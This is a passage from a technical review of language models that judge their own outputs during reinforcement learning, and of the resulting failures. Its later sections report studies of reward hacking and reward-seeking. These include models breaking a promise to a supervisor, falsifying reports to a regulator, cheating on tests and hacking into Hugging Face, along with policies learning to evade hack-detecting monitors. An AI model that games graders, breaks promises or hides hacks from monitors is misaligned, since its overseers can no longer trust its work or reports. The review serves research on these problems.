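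Differences in starting point and run length may explain why SERL's success seems to conflict with URPO's finding that preference data is essential. SERL started with Qwen3-8B, which had already been through its developers' instruction training, so it was refining a competent judge, whereas URPO had to create one. SERL's runs were also short, with an average gain of about ten points across three tasks within 48 steps, and some self-judging runs collapse later than that.

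### Keeping a critic in step through checkable tasks

*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about a trillion parameters, that judges its own responses. K2 first learns to judge from public and in-house preference data during supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, it writes responses to general prompts, then acts as the critic and compares them in pairs using several rubrics. Some rubrics set out the company's basic values for the assistant, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and others, written by people, cover particular kinds of instruction.

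Moonshot keeps updating the critic on the policy's latest responses to tasks that a program can check. The program marks which solutions are right, so the new labels require no human work. This addresses the drift that Ackermann and colleagues analysed.

The approach assumes that learning to recognise a correct proof or a working program also makes the critic better at judging an essay. Moonshot says it does and credits the method with broad improvements, but its description of the critic includes no experiment that tests this. URPO provides little support for the idea, since adding reasoning problems barely changed the model's judging. Moonshot also does not make clear whether the actor and critic keep identical weights during reinforcement learning or become separately updated copies.

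### Writing the criteria for a smaller judge

*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) splits judging between two models. Qwen3-8B writes the responses and, with a different prompt, a rubric for each question. A frozen model with 1.7 billion parameters then uses the rubric to score each response from 0 to 1. Training alternates between 50 steps on writing responses and 50 on writing rubrics.

A good rubric should help the small judge tell better responses from worse ones, so training needs preference pairs. In their main configuration, Li and colleagues pair a current response with one that the policy wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier, and assume that the later one is better. If the judge's scores for the two are $s_{\text{later}}$ and $s_{\text{earlier}}$, the rubric's reward is

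$$0.7\,(s_{\text{later}} - s_{\text{earlier}}) + 0.3\,f$$

where $f$ is 1 if the rubric has a valid format and 0 otherwise. A valid rubric that leads to scores of 0.8 and 0.5 earns 0.51.

The rubrics became much more specific during training. For a problem about the largest area with a perimeter of 48, the rubric put 80% of the weight on whether the response answered 144. A small judge can check that easily, but if the larger model had the wrong answer, its rubric would reward the same mistake.

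The assumption that later responses are better is riskier, because a rubric earns reward for picking up any difference that separates new responses from old ones. If responses have been getting longer, a rubric that favours length will separate them well, and the next 50 steps will make responses longer still.

Li and colleagues compared policies trained with different rewards on 12 benchmarks, and tested most of the reward sources on RewardBench 2:

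| Source of reward | RewardBench 2 | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork scalar reward model | 86.4% | 59.7% |
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1, prompted | 36.6% | 66.7% |
| Rubrics from Qwen3-8B, prompted | 26.2% | 67.5% |
| Rubric writer trained first, then frozen | 46.0% | 68.3% |
| EvoLM | 46.0% | 69.3% |

The scalar model is another example of a reward model that ranks accurately but trains a policy poorly. It is much less certain that training both skills together helps. EvoLM's one-point lead over the frozen rubric writer comes entirely from one coding benchmark and one chat benchmark. Across five judge sizes, the policy's average varied irregularly between 66.5% and 69.3%, so a one-point difference could easily be noise.

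They also ran the most direct test of sharing, training one network for both jobs in one run and two separate networks in another. The policies averaged 69.3% in both runs. The separate rubric writer scored slightly higher on RewardBench 2, at 48.4%, but the shared network needed half the memory. In this experiment, a separate judge that kept learning kept up with the policy as well as a shared one did.

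### DeepSeek-V4

The largest case is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), whose bigger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active per token. DeepSeek dropped the scalar reward models it had used for R1 and used the policy network itself as a generative reward model, which scores responses to hard-to-check tasks using rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains the network to judge and write jointly. Programs and test cases still provide the reward for tasks that are easy to check.

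DeepSeek claims that the scores are highly robust, because the model can use its full reasoning ability when it judges, and that the method achieves better results with only a small, diverse set of human annotations. Both claims are plausible, since RLLM's results also showed that a judge's reasoning ability matters. But DeepSeek does not report an ablation of the joint training, the accuracy of the judging, or the number of annotations. It also does not explain how it calculates the judge's own reward.

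DeepSeek applied the joint training to specialist models, not to the model it released. It trained specialists in areas such as maths, coding and instruction following, then used more than ten of them as teachers for one final model. The final model writes its own responses and learns to match the teachers' probabilities for each token, a method called on-policy distillation. This method replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of the previous version. V4's strong benchmark results therefore show that joint training can be part of a successful large-scale process, but not how much it contributed.

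### How the designs compare

| Design | Who writes | Who scores | What trains the scoring | Anchor outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | Llama 2 70B | The same model, one response at a time | 1,630 judging examples, before the first round | Human rankings in the seed data |
| URPO | Qwen2.5-7B and others | The same model, eight responses at once | Agreement with known rankings, throughout | Preference data and checkable problems |
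| SERL | Qwen3-8B | The same model, in pairs | Agreement with its own overall ranking | None during training |
| Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 | The same model as critic, in pairs, with rubrics | Preference data, then the policy's responses to checkable tasks | Preference data, program checks and human-written rubrics |
| EvoLM | Qwen3-8B | A frozen 1.7B model, using the policy's rubrics | The gap in scores between later and earlier responses | The frozen judge, but no outside labels |
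| DeepSeek-V4 | Specialist versions of V4 | The same network, with rubrics | Reinforcement learning, jointly with writing | A small set of human annotations |

### Getting round the shortage of labels

The 2019 attempt had far more policy episodes than labels. Later designs get round that imbalance in several ways.

Models trained in both roles need fewer labels because a modern language model can already compare two answers when asked. Training only has to improve that ability. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, 1,630 judging examples raised agreement with people by almost 14 points. The policy training that followed was also short, at about 11,000 preference pairs over two rounds, and did not damage the judging.

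Reinforcement learning also gets more out of each label. In URPO, the model writes eight different judgements of the same ranked responses and learns from how well each one agrees with the ranking. That probably slows overfitting, because the model has no single fixed judgement to memorise. URPO performed best overall with equal amounts of preference, reasoning and open-ended data, and doubling the share of preference data raised its RewardBench score by only 0.2 points.

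The other solution is to create labels during policy training. Kimi K2 gets them from programs, EvoLM from the policy's older responses and SERL from the model's own votes. SERL reverses the old imbalance, with 24 judgements for every four responses. A program's check can show that the judge was wrong about an answer, but SERL's votes can only show that the model's judgements disagree, so they can't correct a mistake that it makes every time.

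## 2025–2026: what goes wrong when a policy is rewarded by its own judgement

Training moves a policy towards whatever its judge accepts, so a consistent mistake in self-judging can do increasing harm as training continues. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured this harm by training models on their own judgements and checking the results against true answers that the models never saw.

### More approval, no more right answers

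Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In each round of the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model did three things:

1. It wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. It scored each answer from 0 to 1 and accepted those with at least 0.5. It saw the question, the final answer and the working, but no reference answer.
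3. It trained with DPO on pairs of answers to the same question, one that it had accepted and one that it had rejected.

Zhou then checked the model's final answers to 1,319 test questions against the known solutions. This check was not used in the prompts or rewards. Averaged over three runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

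Training had changed the policy's answers as well as the judge. On a sample of 128 test questions, Zhou kept the untrained model as the judge, and it accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the share rose from 44% to 93%. The accepted wrong answers had become shorter on average, so padding does not explain the increase. In a control run, Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with the true answers and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose by about three points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed.

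Zhou deliberately kept accuracy this low by switching off the model's reasoning and asking for a format that lists the final answer before the working. The same model solved 93% of these problems when it worked on them as a judge, so the judge could have caught nearly all of the policy's mistakes.

### How large the gap can get

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate and $m$ its false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts most of the right answers and some of the wrong ones:

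$$\text{pass rate} = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between what the judge reports and what is true:

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a$$

Before training, the accuracy $a$ was 0.209, $f$ was 0.651 and $m$ was about 0.036, so the gap was $0.791 \times 0.651 - 0.209 \times 0.036$, or 0.51. In the first of the three runs, $f$ rose to 0.906 while $m$ hardly changed. Accuracy was about 0.20, so the gap was about 0.72. The gap averaged 0.735 over all three runs, close to the limit of 0.791 set by the starting accuracy.

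More than two thirds of the final gap existed before any training, when the judge was already accepting most wrong answers. Training on the judge's verdicts widened the gap.

The limit is little more than the fact that a judge cannot accept more than 100% of answers, but it helps show where to worry. When Zhou let a policy reason step by step, it got 84% of a related set of maths problems right, and the gap was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy was 89% and the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were true. High accuracy leaves the judge few wrong answers to accept, but it does not make the judge good at rejecting them. In the step-by-step run, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. The danger is greatest on problems at the edge of a model's ability, which are also the ones developers most want it to learn from.

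Not every run goes wrong. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as policy and judge, using five random seeds and 256 test questions. In three runs, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly and the judge accepted no more wrong answers than before. A developer who ran the experiment only once could easily have concluded that the method was safe.

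### More judges, the same errors

Perhaps the policy had only learned the quirks of one judge. Zhou tested this by showing its answers to models that had played no part in training. These are the shares of wrong answers that each judge accepted in the first run:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
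| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

Across the three runs, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers on average after training. If its members had erred independently in the first run, all three would have accepted $0.91 \times 0.57 \times 0.92$, or about 47%, of the wrong answers. The panel actually accepted 55%, close to the 57% that its strictest member accepted alone, so the other two judges rejected few of the wrong answers that member had missed.

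Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73% on the 128-question sample, while accuracy stayed the same. The share accepted by Qwen3 14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible, so is any panel in which an extra vote in favour never changes an acceptance to a rejection. In that case, making wrong answers look more plausible raises the panel's false-positive rate, whether acceptance requires one vote, a majority or unanimity. Ensembles of scalar reward models have much the same weakness when their members share a bias.

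### Answering before judging

The original judge was already instructed to solve the problem independently. Zhou tried firmer instructions to recompute the answer and reject when unsure, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on the 128-question sample. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and accept only if the two matched, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout.

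Hiding the policy's answer from the judge worked equally well. With the answer hidden, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones on the full test set.

If a judge solves each problem without being influenced by the policy's answer and accepts only answers that match its own, a wrong answer can pass only when the judge makes the same mistake. The false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed the judge's error rate on the problems the policy got wrong, which was about 7% here. A judge that accepts 71.9% of wrong answers cannot be comparing them with an independent solution, whatever its instructions are.

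Zhou also trained policies on the verdicts of a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. Accuracy again stayed flat, so the experiment shows that this reward is hard to exploit but not that training on it improves the policy.

Having the judge write its own solution first helps only if the judge can solve the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems, without training. Qwen3 1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge chose among them. When Qwen3 1.7B was also the judge, the gap between its verdicts and the unit test results was 0.59 for the programs it chose. Writing its own solution first increased the gap to 0.64, because most of its solutions were wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, writing a solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23.

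This method also needs answers that a program can match, so it can't be used for essays or advice. Some of its success may come from longer reasoning. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge, which scored answers, could write 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problems, Qwen3 4B, could write up to 2,048 and reason first. The solving judge's false-positive rate was about 0.5% in all three runs that used it as the reward, but with one of those three seeds the rate had also stayed low under the ordinary judge.

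The 7% limit also depends on the policy being hobbled, because most of its mistakes were on problems the judge could solve easily. A policy that reasons as fully as its judge would fail mainly on problems the judge also fails on, where the judge's own solution is a much weaker check.

### Voting on the answer

Many self-rewarding methods for maths take the model's judgement from a vote among its own answers instead of a written verdict. The policy answers a question several times, the most common answer serves as the label, and every response that agrees with it earns a reward of 1.

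He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. Under the usual objective with a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, as in the derivation of DPO. A reward of 1 for the majority answer therefore multiplies its odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose $\beta = 1$, the majority answer is wrong and has a probability of 40%, and the right answer has 30%. If each round of training reached its optimum and the next round started from there, the probabilities would be:

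| Round | Majority answer (wrong) | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% |

Real updates move in the same direction, but only part of the way. He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes and each update makes it more likely, the policy ends up giving only that answer. Voting strengthens the model's initial preference, which helps on questions where the first majority was right and hurts on the rest.

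Taken literally, the theorem predicts that accuracy will level off at the share of questions with a correct first majority. When He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 17,000 maths problems, voting at first matched training on true answers, but accuracy then fell, rather than levelling off, while the reward kept rising. In quick tests on seven models, with settings chosen to speed up the process, the share of correct rewards eventually dropped below 1% every time. That can happen only if the majority answers change, so the policy must be learning something more general than a fixed answer to each question. It could, for instance, learn to end every response with the same number, so that they all agree. In an example from *Co-rewarding*, a 2025 paper on preventing such collapses, a policy trained on its own votes simplified a fraction correctly, added the two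 numbers the question asked for to get 142, and then gave its final answer as 0.

He et al. tuned four training settings for five such rewards, some based on votes and others on the model's confidence. With nearly every combination, the policy's performance eventually declined. Even with the most stable settings, the policy collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Among the confidence rewards, rewarding high total probability led to very short responses, and rewarding low average entropy led to repetition.

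Small datasets were an exception. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems did not cause a collapse, while training on 512 or more did. The researchers think that with so few problems, the model memorises answers without changing its general behaviour much. When they trained on 32 problems where the majority answer was nearly always wrong, accuracy on two maths competitions still improved, so some of the early gains from self-rewarding do not depend on correct rewards.

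### A slower-moving copy as judge

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of separating the votes from the policy. In one, a larger model rephrases each question, and the majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other. In the other, the votes come from a teacher, a copy of the policy whose weights move about 1% of the way towards the policy's per step at the start of training and about 0.01% by the end. If the policy finds a trick such as answering 0, it gains nothing from it until the teacher has learned the trick too.

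Rephrasing kept training stable on one set of maths problems, but the policy still collapsed on another, called DAPO-14k. The slow teacher was stable on both. These are the results on three maths tests for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on DAPO-14k:

| Source of the labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 86.6% | 87.2% | 61.8% |
| Votes by the current policy | 78.6% | 91.7% | 50.0% |
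| Votes on rephrased questions | 78.4% | 88.0% | 51.2% |
| Votes by a frozen copy | 78.0% | 88.4% | 51.7% |
| Votes by the slow teacher | 80.6% | 94.0% | 54.4% |

The results in the second row look good for a method whose validation accuracy collapsed, so they probably come from a checkpoint before the collapse. The frozen copy's labels stayed about as accurate as they were at the start, while the slow teacher's labels became more accurate during training and the accuracy of the current policy's labels fell to almost zero.

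Nothing in the design prevents a slow teacher from eventually following the policy into the same failure. Zhang and colleagues' training curves cover only about 300 steps, whereas He and colleagues' best-tuned runs lasted roughly three times as long before collapsing.

### Wrong answers that earn a reward

Suppose a policy answers a question 16 times. Ten responses give the same wrong answer, four are right, and two share a different wrong answer. A majority vote rewards the ten and not the four, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. The more confident the policy is in its mistake, the more responses are rewarded for it. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this a self-confirming loop in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* and ask which of the wrong rewards cause the harm.

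They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on synthetic arithmetic, with rewards set by majority vote, and used the true answers to correct some of those rewards. Without corrections, the policy reached 57.6% accuracy. Rewarding every right answer that the vote had rejected raised this to 74.8%. Removing 30% of the rewards given to wrong answers raised it to 75.4%, and removing all of them raised it to 96.0%. The first two corrections may not have fixed equal numbers of errors, but the researchers found the same asymmetry when they held the total amount of error constant. The asymmetry also fits what Aggarwal and colleagues saw with the small verifier that accepted too many wrong answers.

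Their method, RLER, trains two copies of the policy on different parts of the data and pools their answers in one vote. When the copies disagree, it gives partial credit in proportion to an answer's share of the votes, and it trains on fewer of the responses that support the majority. At the end, it merges the two copies into one model. Tan and colleagues compared it with other rewards, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model and six maths tests:

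| Source of reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight answers right |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's verdicts on its answers | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Training on the model's verdicts halved its accuracy. In the same paper, training on verdicts also lowered accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on other maths problems, but raised it for two smaller models on arithmetic and for another Qwen2.5 model on general questions. The last column shows that every method without true answers left the model less likely to find a right answer in eight attempts than before training, so part of the gain in average accuracy came from settling on answers it could already produce.

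RLER's two copies helped, but Zhou's panel of three model families did not. The copies started from the same weights, but training on different data soon made their answers diverge, and Tan and colleagues credit this diversity with part of the benefit. Diversity is unlikely to be the whole reason, since Zhou's panel also combined different models. In RLER, each copy answers the question itself and the method compares the answers, whereas the members of Zhou's panel all rated the same finished answer.

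### Outside truth about the questions

The methods described so far assume that someone supplies sensible questions, but some systems have the model write the questions too. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that writes short Python programs and then predicts their output. They varied the reward for predictions and the filter that selected programs for training. The reward depended either on the program's true output or on how many of the model's 16 predictions agreed. The filter ran each program twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times.

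They repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language whose programs can never give ambiguous output. The ranges cover two ways of rewarding the model for its questions:

| Filter | Reward for predictions | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | True output | Under 1% | 50–58% |
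| Off | Agreement | Under 1% | 18–38% |

Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. That is clearly right for Python. Without the filter, the model filled its training data with programs whose output varied from run to run, and even a reward based on the true output became uninformative. In the tiny language, though, a reward based on the true output prevented collapse without a filter.

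The filter relies on an outside source of truth, a Python interpreter. Anyone who can run it also has the true output of every program it admits, and could use that as the reward. Well-posed questions do not always prevent collapse, since voting still collapsed on the maths problems used by He and colleagues, which had definite answers. Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps, so their filtered runs with an agreement reward may have ended before they could collapse.

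When the filter let through 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training data rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out programs hardly changed. Held-out accuracy was still 65% when the filter let through 20%, then fell to 0.4% at 40%, so a developer watching only that score would have had little warning. The exact thresholds are doubtful because individual runs must vary a good deal. In another run, the filter began letting through 5% only after step 150, and accuracy fell to 48%, far lower than when it had let through 5% from the start.

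### Errors the model starts with

A slow teacher and a judge that solves the problem first both protect against errors that the policy picks up during training, but they do little about errors that the model had from the beginning. If the model consistently misreads a certain kind of question, its teacher does too, and a judge built from the same model will reach the same wrong answer and accept it. Correcting such an error takes information from outside the model, such as a known answer, a program's output or a person's label.

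Little outside information may be needed if answers are easy enough to check. A study by He and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination is hard, but checking one only takes arithmetic. The models judged their own solutions using the puzzle's rules instead of an answer key. After about 200 steps, the judgements became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them, but they then recovered and the policy kept improving. An instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model went from just over 60% to more than 80%. On GSM8K, by contrast, checking an answer properly means solving the problem again, and Zhou's judge skipped that step unless the format required it.

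Open-ended writing can't be graded by matching an answer or checking a simple rule, and a judge may also favour its own style. Malik and colleagues, for example, found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were trained from.

GRPO cancels any bonus that applies equally to every response in a group, so a preference of this kind need not distort self-judging. But if the judge favours a feature that varies among its own responses, such as a familiar turn of phrase, training will make that feature more common. Comparing a model's responses only with one another also cannot show that a person would have written something better, which is still possible with even the best current models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.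 This is a reason to use outside labels alongside self-judging, as URPO and DeepSeek-V4 do.

Zhou suggests extending the idea of answering first to open-ended tasks by having the judge commit to a rubric or set of tests before it reads the response. Nobody has yet shown that this works under training pressure. As with EvoLM, the rubric can contain the model's own mistakes.

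## 2025–2026: policies that aim at the score

GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. If part of a policy's reasoning is about what the grader is likely to check, and the response scores well, training makes that reasoning more likely along with the rest of the response. A policy can therefore learn to reason about its grader, even though no part of the reward depends on that reasoning.

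Training doesn't put this pressure on a scalar reward model, because the model's outputs can't change its labels. The model can learn biases from those labels, but training never reinforces it for influencing the responses it scores.

### Seeking reward and hacking it

Reward-seeking is a policy's tendency to aim at whatever it believes its grader rewards, rather than at the task. Reward hacking is scoring highly without doing the task as intended. People often confuse the two, according to Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, which gives an example of each combination:

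| | Does the task as intended | Scores highly in an unintended way |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about what will score highly | Considers faking the test results, expects a grader to notice, and solves the task | Considers faking the test results, expects a higher score, and does it |
| Does not | Solves the task without thinking about reward | Steers a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race |

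A policy that solves a task because it expects a grader to notice cheating produces the same code as one that simply solves it. Both earn the same score, so training doesn't favor either. The two policies behave differently once they believe that no grader is present or that the grader has a flaw. Meinke sees this in an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that action, so Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of high scores.

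### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To tell the two kinds of policy apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders and watched whether their behaviour followed. The project, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, mostly used harmless choices of coding style. One was whether to build a list in Python with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an ordinary loop. The test has four steps:

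1. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in a world where the grader gives higher scores to comprehensions. It writes a matching set in which users prefer loops.
2. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the tested model on both sets, about 20 million tokens in all.
3. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Both copies solve the same coding problems, and a count shows how often each uses comprehensions.

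The documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI acting on those preferences, because the model could then simply imitate the example. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might not believe the prompt or might recognise that it was being tested.

The documents include a second party's preference because, in early trials that described only one party's, models assumed that the others agreed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law.

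Let $p_1$ be the share of solutions with comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops, and $p_2$ the share when the preferences are swapped. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

If $p_1$ is 80% and $p_2$ is 30%, the gap is $1.39 + 0.85$, or about 2.2. A positive gap means that the model favors the grader. A gap of zero could mean that the model gives both parties equal weight, ignores both, or failed to recall the documents.

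Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training to please users had been the least effective of the three.

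### Four checkpoints of one o3 run

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, from a reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The parties were the grader, users, leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. For each checkpoint, the researchers fine-tuned 36 models, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

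Between the earliest and latest checkpoints, the average gap grew for all three pairs that included the grader and changed comparatively little for the other pairs. The growth was clear on short Python problems, for instance, but mixed on a set of longer programming exercises.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and can finish the task only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of runs in which it did so:

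| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.7 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty cut the rate to 9%, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. In a second test, on falsifying reports to a regulator, the gap was also small early in training and large late in training.

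Højmark and colleagues examined whether the gap grows only because later checkpoints learn the documents better, and found that this did not adequately account for the change. Neither did longer reasoning or the several other explanations they examined. The flat results for the other pairs do not rule out better learning, because a model that gives users and leadership equal weight will show a gap near zero between them however well it remembers what each prefers.

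Someone reading the models' reasoning might have missed the trend, because the early and late checkpoints wrote about graders at almost the same rate, in 30–32% of transcripts, on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. But results depend on the test. An earlier study found that metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's own scenario, increased over the same run.

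Some of this reasoning may never appear in writing. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which is direct evidence that representing the grader can help a policy score well.

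Training that rewards cheating also seems to strengthen reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained two models on coding tasks in which cheating on the tests earned full reward. The researchers tested how far the models' choice between comprehensions and loops followed the grader. The average shift for gpt-oss-120b was 33 percentage points without this training and 86 with it. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points without and 15 with. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the training had apparently taught them something broader than those specific cheats.

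### A replication that found no effect

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary reinforcement learning comes from one run of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project for a course in AI safety research, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published checkpoints from before and after the model's reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The project found no such growth in reward-seeking.

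Several differences could explain this. Olmo 3 is a fairly small model, with at most 32 billion parameters, and may have learned less about how developers train and grade language models, and a model cannot aim at a grader it does not represent. Olmo's developers had also trained it on preference pairs with DPO before this stage, which may have changed the habits it started reinforcement learning with. The o3 run may also have been longer or more varied.

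The other possibility is that the test missed something. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that if it has no effect on a new model, the cause could be either a lack of reward-seeking or a poor setup. The setup may have suited Kimi poorly, since its behaviour shifted by only 15 points even after training that rewarded cheating. Documents about OpenAI's graders and leadership may have less effect on a model from another company.

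The Olmo result still counts against the claim that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards always makes a model noticeably reward-seeking. Running the same test at several points in other open models' training would show whether o3 or Olmo is the exception.

### Why a habit spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) studies more generally why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures the training pressures behind such changes. They checked the framework against several models and reinforcement learning setups. They hope that finding the pressures that spread a bad trait will let developers remove the cause.

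The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which DPO also uses, gives a simple example of such a pressure. Multiply each response's probability by $e^{sr}$ and rescale, with $s$ growing slowly from zero. If $p$ is the share of responses that have some trait, then

$$\frac{dp}{ds} = p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where $\bar r_{\text{with}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{without}}$ are the average rewards of responses with and without the trait. The speed depends on how common the trait is and on how much better those responses score. With an advantage of 0.2 points, a trait found in half of all responses spreads about 25 times as fast as one found in 1% of them.

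Training can reinforce a trait that does not itself cause higher reward. If a policy thinks about its grader mostly when it is working carefully, the careful work earns the reward, but training also reinforces the thoughts about the grader. A developer could not stop those thoughts by making the grader harder to fool.

The formula also leaves out generalisation. A network uses the same weights for every task, so practice on one task can strengthen a habit on all the others. This matters for the framework's prediction that, with the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

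A small calculation for a policy with one logit per strategy shows how that could happen. With an advantage and step size of 1, a rare strategy that starts at probability $p_0$ takes about $1/p_0$ updates to become common. Suppose each task has its own trick, which appears in 1% of responses and works only on that task, while reasoning about the grader appears in 0.1% of responses and works equally well on every task. Each trick would take about 100 updates on its own task to become common, while reasoning about the grader would take about 1,000 updates on any mixture of tasks.

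| Number of tasks | Total updates until the tricks are common | Total updates until grader reasoning is common |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The tricks dominate when there are five tasks, but with 50, reasoning about the grader becomes dominant long before the policy has had enough practice at any one trick. The change occurs when the number of tasks equals the ratio of the starting probabilities, which is 10 here. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, has a similar boundary. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to dominate, and this relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot.

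The calculation assumes that reasoning about the grader transfers perfectly between tasks and earns as much reward as a trick specific to one task. Real networks will fall short of both assumptions, which raises the number of tasks needed. But current training is already very varied. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection trained its open model Beam by reinforcement learning on software engineering, maths, web search, professional work and other tasks. The run produced over 100 million attempts in four weeks, and the model's capabilities were still improving with more compute. This does not show that Beam seeks reward, but its training has the variety that would favour reward-seeking according to the theory.

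### Confining hacks to removable weights

The obvious remedy for reward hacking is to add a monitor that reads each response and lowers the reward when it detects a hack. The monitor then becomes part of the reward model, and the policy can exploit its errors too. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that such penalties can teach a policy to hack in ways the monitor cannot detect.

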